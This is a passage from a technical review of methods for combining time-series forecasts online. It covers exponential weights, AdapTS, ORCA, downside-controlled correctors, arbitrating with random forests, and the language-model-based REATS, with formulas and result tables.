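2. When the outcome arrives, compute the losses of the current setting, its neighbours in the grid and any others that look promising. Divide these losses by their median.
3. Update a smoothed loss for each setting tested, with 90% of the old value and 10% of the new.
4. Subtract a bonus that is larger for settings with fewer tests, and pick the setting with the lowest result for the next round.

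For setting $a$, with smoothed loss $\bar\ell_a$ and $n_a$ tests so far, the quantity in the last step is

$$U_a=\bar\ell_a-0.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln(t+1)}{n_a+1}}.$$

The bonus is large compared with the differences in loss that need to be detected. After 1,000 rounds, a setting with 500 tests has a bonus of 0.059 and one with 700 has 0.050. The gap between these bonuses is 0.9% of a typical loss, which is more than the margin between the best Gibbs rule and the best simple rule in two of the three rolling tests. Selection will therefore tend to keep alternating between settings with similar losses, even after many rounds.

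A bandit rule isn't necessary here either, since the user can score every setting. Skipping some settings saves computing time, but the basic version still tested three of its four learning rates per round on average. A second layer of exponential weights over all four rates would use every loss. The study didn't test a version with a fixed rate, so the benefit of adapting the rate is unknown.

### Adding a small model to a pretrained one

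A *pretrained* forecasting model learns from a large collection of series and then forecasts new ones without further fitting, as Chronos-2 did in the French load test. Lee, Toner and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Online Adaption for Time Series Foundation Model Forecasts*, leave such a model unchanged and combine its forecast with one from a small linear model that learns from the series as it arrives. Their method, *AdapTS*, updates the linear model and the combination weights every 200 time steps.

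The loss is the *mean absolute scaled error* (MASE), which divides the forecast's average absolute error by that of simply repeating the last season's values. Let $\ell_{P,s}$ and $\ell_{L,s}$ be the average losses of the pretrained and linear models in update $s$. A slow rule gives the pretrained model a weight based on all past losses:

$$w^{\text{slow}}_\tau=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(\eta\sum_{s=1}^{\tau}(\ell_{P,s}-\ell_{L,s})\right)}.$$

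A fast rule uses only the last $B$ updates:

$$w^{\text{fast}}_\tau=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(\eta\sum_{s=\tau-B+1}^{\tau}(\ell_{P,s}-\ell_{L,s})\right)}.$$

Both are exponential weights for two forecasters. A third rule compares the losses $\ell_{F,s}$ and $\ell_{S,s}$ that the fast and slow combinations incurred, and merges their weights:

$$\beta_\tau=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(\eta\sum_{s=1}^{\tau}(\ell_{F,s}-\ell_{S,s})\right)},\qquad w_\tau=\beta_\tau w^{\text{fast}}_\tau+(1-\beta_\tau)w^{\text{slow}}_\tau.$$

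The merged rule is a small example of a second layer that weights several look-back windows. Lee and colleagues set $\eta=0.5$ and $B=5$ in advance for all data. The fast window is therefore 1,000 time steps long, which is about six weeks for hourly data or ten days for quarter-hourly data.

AdapTS reduced the error in all 129 tested combinations of five pretrained models (TTM, TimesFM, VisionTS, Chronos and Moirai), nine data sets and three horizons (30, 96 and 336 steps). The tests excluded TimesFM on two data sets that were in its training data. The reductions in MASE ranged from 0.006, or 0.5%, for TTM on one hourly transformer series to 1.591, or 52%, for TimesFM at the longest horizon on weather data.

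### How much of the gain comes from the weights?

AdapTS both adds a forecaster and learns weights. To separate the effects of these two changes, we can compare it with a fixed weight of one half, which Lee and colleagues also tried. The next table gives the reduction in MASE relative to the pretrained models alone, averaged over the three horizons. The four data sets whose names start with ETT contain measurements from electricity transformers, two hourly and two every 15 minutes.

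| Data | Plain average with the linear model | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 (hourly) | 3.9% | 4.4% |
| ETTh2 (hourly) | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| ETTm1 (15 minutes) | 12.2% | 15.8% |
| ETTm2 (15 minutes) | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| US weather | 6.0% | 7.9% |
| Weather (10 minutes) | 14.0% | 22.4% |
| Solar power | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| Electricity use | 9.2% | 11.9% |
| Road traffic | 4.4% | 7.9% |
| Average | 7.3% | 9.8% |

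About three quarters of the average gain comes from adding the linear model with equal weights. Learning the weights provides the rest, lowering the error by 2.9% compared with the plain average. Learned weights help most on the 10-minute weather data, where the pretrained models differed most in quality. At the longest horizon, TimesFM had a MASE of 3.08 and TTM had 1.58. Learning the weights helps in such cases because it can reduce the weight on a forecaster that has failed, which the plain average keeps at one half.

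The linear model was also a strong forecaster on its own, with a lower error than TTM, generally the best of the pretrained models, in 18 of 27 cases. On one road sensor, TTM reproduced the daily cycle but missed the weekend drop in traffic, which the linear model had learned. The error from combining the two was on average 4.1% lower than TTM's, but only 2.1% lower than that of the better model in each case.

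The choice of look-back window mattered less than either of these steps. Averaged over all data sets and horizons, the merged rule's error was 0.3% lower than the slow rule's and 0.2% lower than the fast rule's. The fast rule did about as well as the merged rule on seven data sets, but was about 1% worse on electricity use and traffic, which have the most series. The slow rule fell furthest behind on ETTm2, also by about 1%.

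Even these differences aren't purely due to the window, because the fast rule also stays closer to equal weights when both rules use the same learning rate. If the linear model's MASE is 0.1 lower at every update, the fast rule gives it 56% of the weight, while the slow rule gives it 92% after 50 updates.

### Newer models and correctors

*A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) lists AdapTS, under its later name ELF, among methods that adapt to new data while keeping the pretrained model fixed. Other researchers have since replaced the separate linear forecaster with a *corrector*, which predicts the pretrained model's error and adjusts its forecast. In *Learning the Context of Errors*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that a separate forecaster adds little when the pretrained model is consistently better. Their corrector uses both the recent data and the pretrained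 model's forecast.

Dai and colleagues' method, ORCA, takes a weighted average of the corrected and original forecasts. The weights depend exponentially on a discounted average of past absolute errors. Each new error counts for 20% of that average, so the memory is about five updates. They tested ORCA with five recent pretrained models (Chronos-2, Moirai 2.0, TiRex, TimesFM 2.5 and Sundial) on eight data sets. The mean squared error fell by 6.3% on average. It fell in 90% of the 40 pairs of model and data set, and the largest increase was 3.3%.

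A further test on six of the data sets separates the corrector from the weights:

| Version | Average reduction in squared error |
|---|---|
| Corrector with exponential weights | 6.51% |
| Corrector alone, always applied in full | 5.23% |
| Corrector with a switch to whichever forecast did better recently | 3.80% |

The corrector alone achieves 80% of the gain. Switching between the two forecasts does worse than not weighting them at all, as expected if recent errors are a noisy guide.

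The exponential weights may have stayed close to 50%. ORCA divides the difference in smoothed errors by 0.1 before applying the exponential, so a difference of 0.01 moves the weight only from 50% to 52.5%. The models' root mean squared errors ranged from about 0.06 to 0.5, and the corrector usually changed these errors by a few per cent. A plain average of the corrected and original forecasts would be a useful benchmark for the weights.

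Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, value learned weights mainly as protection against a harmful corrector. They combine a fixed model's forecast with those of two correctors, one fitted in advance and one that keeps learning, using ordinary exponential weights with $\eta=0.1$ and no cut-off. They divide every loss by the fixed model's mean squared error on earlier data to put all series on one scale. The rule uses a loss only after the whole forecast period has passed (96 steps in the main test).

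The tests used seven data sets and four fixed models, including the pretrained Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM 2.5. Across the 28 pairs of data set and model, the change in squared error ranged from a 0.15% increase to an 11.5% reduction. Varying the learning rate over a sixfold range changed the error by at most 1.14%.

The starting weights mattered more in one case. On exchange rates, the corrector that kept learning would have raised the squared error of the model PatchTST by 65% if used alone. When only those two forecasts were combined, with equal starting weights, the corrector kept half the weight until the first losses arrived at step 96. Its weight then fell to zero within about 60 steps, but the error over the whole series was still 5.8% higher than PatchTST's. Kim and colleagues avoided this by first running the same rule on earlier data they had set aside, so the corrector started the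 test with almost no weight.

The method also reduced the mean squared error of official day-ahead electricity demand forecasts in all seven European zones tested, whereas a single corrector could more than double it. But when the method learned from provisional demand figures, it improved the forecasts in only four zones, as measured against the final figures. Learning from the final figures restored the gain in all seven, even when they arrived 30 days late. The correctors had learned the same bias from the provisional data, so no convex combination of them could remove it.

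### Predicting which forecaster will do well

The French temperature study used decision trees to anticipate forecast errors. *Arbitrage of forecasting experts* (Cerqueira, Torgo and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to every forecaster in a pool. Its method, *arbitrating*, trains a random forest for each forecaster to predict that forecaster's absolute error from the latest values of the series and from features such as trend, skewness and volatility.

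For each new forecast, arbitrating first keeps the half of the forecasters with the lowest average error over the last 50 observations. It then gives more weight to those with lower predicted errors. Finally, it shifts weight away from forecasters whose predictions closely resemble those of a higher-ranked one.

Cerqueira and colleagues tested this with 50 forecasters on 62 series of 949 to 3,000 observations, including electricity, water use, share prices and river flows. Their test was a direct comparison with exponential weights and other regret-minimising rules. In the next table, a draw means that the two errors differ by less than 1% of the plain average's error. The numbers in brackets count wins with a probability above 95%.

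| Compared with | Arbitrating wins | Draws | Arbitrating loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share | 56 (27) | 6 | 0 |
| Exponential weights | 39 (9) | 23 | 0 |
| Equal weights | 35 (24) | 24 | 3 |
| Weights from recent losses | 24 (19) | 35 | 3 |
| ML-Poly | 14 (2) | 43 | 5 |
| Plain average of the recent best half | 13 (10) | 45 | 4 |

Arbitrating never lost to exponential weights, but only nine of its 39 wins were clear. ML-Poly, which also uses only past losses, came much closer to arbitrating, as did the plain average of the better half of the pool. So most of the benefit doesn't require predicting errors from features. By average rank, exponential weights were just ahead of equal weights, and fixed share was well behind both.

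On the 33 series with 3,000 observations, Cerqueira and colleagues also tried windows of 3 to 600 observations for selecting forecasters. Performance was fairly stable except with very short windows, and keeping about half the pool worked best. They used this window only to choose which forecasters stayed in the pool and to measure how similar they were, so the result may not apply to rules that compute weights directly from the window.

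### Weights from a language model

In *REATS*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) use a language model with 1.7 billion parameters to choose the weights. For each forecast, their method describes the recent data in words and numbers, covering trend, noise, seasonality and other features. It also finds the three most similar stretches of the training data and gives the model the weights that would have been best for them. The model then writes a short explanation and a set of percentage weights.

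Zhang and colleagues first trained the language model to imitate explanations and the weights that would have been best in hindsight. They then used reinforcement learning to reward weights that produced lower forecast errors. The main tests combine four forecasters on eight data sets at a horizon of 96 steps.

| Rule | Squared error, four pretrained models | Squared error, four smaller models |
|---|---|---|
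| Equal weights | 0.1902 | 0.3173 |
| Best fixed weights from earlier data | 0.1597 | 0.1352 |
| REATS | 0.1384 | 0.1080 |

Compared with the best fixed weights, REATS reduced the average error by 13.3% for the pretrained models and by 20.1% for the smaller ones. It also did 7.8% better than fixed weights when Zhang and colleagues trained it on the smaller models and then applied it to four unseen pretrained models. Equal weights were a weak benchmark for the smaller models because one of those models had an average error of 1.67.

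In the pool of smaller models, the weather data set accounts for 86% of REATS's gain over fixed weights. REATS had an error of 0.021 on that data set, compared with 0.207 for the best fixed weights. Without it, the average reduction in error falls from 20.1% to 3.5%. The four models had errors between 0.44 and 1.24 on the weather data, but their plain average had an error of only 0.19, so their errors must largely have cancelled. A rule that aims at the best mixture might do well there without a language model.

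Zhang and colleagues didn't compare REATS with online exponential weights. The fixed weights in their tests come from training or validation data, but the gradient version of exponential weights could also have learned from outcomes as they became known during the test period. Another useful benchmark would be to apply the average of the three retrieved sets of weights directly, since removing those sets from the language model's input raised its error from 0.121 to 0.142 before the reinforcement learning stage.
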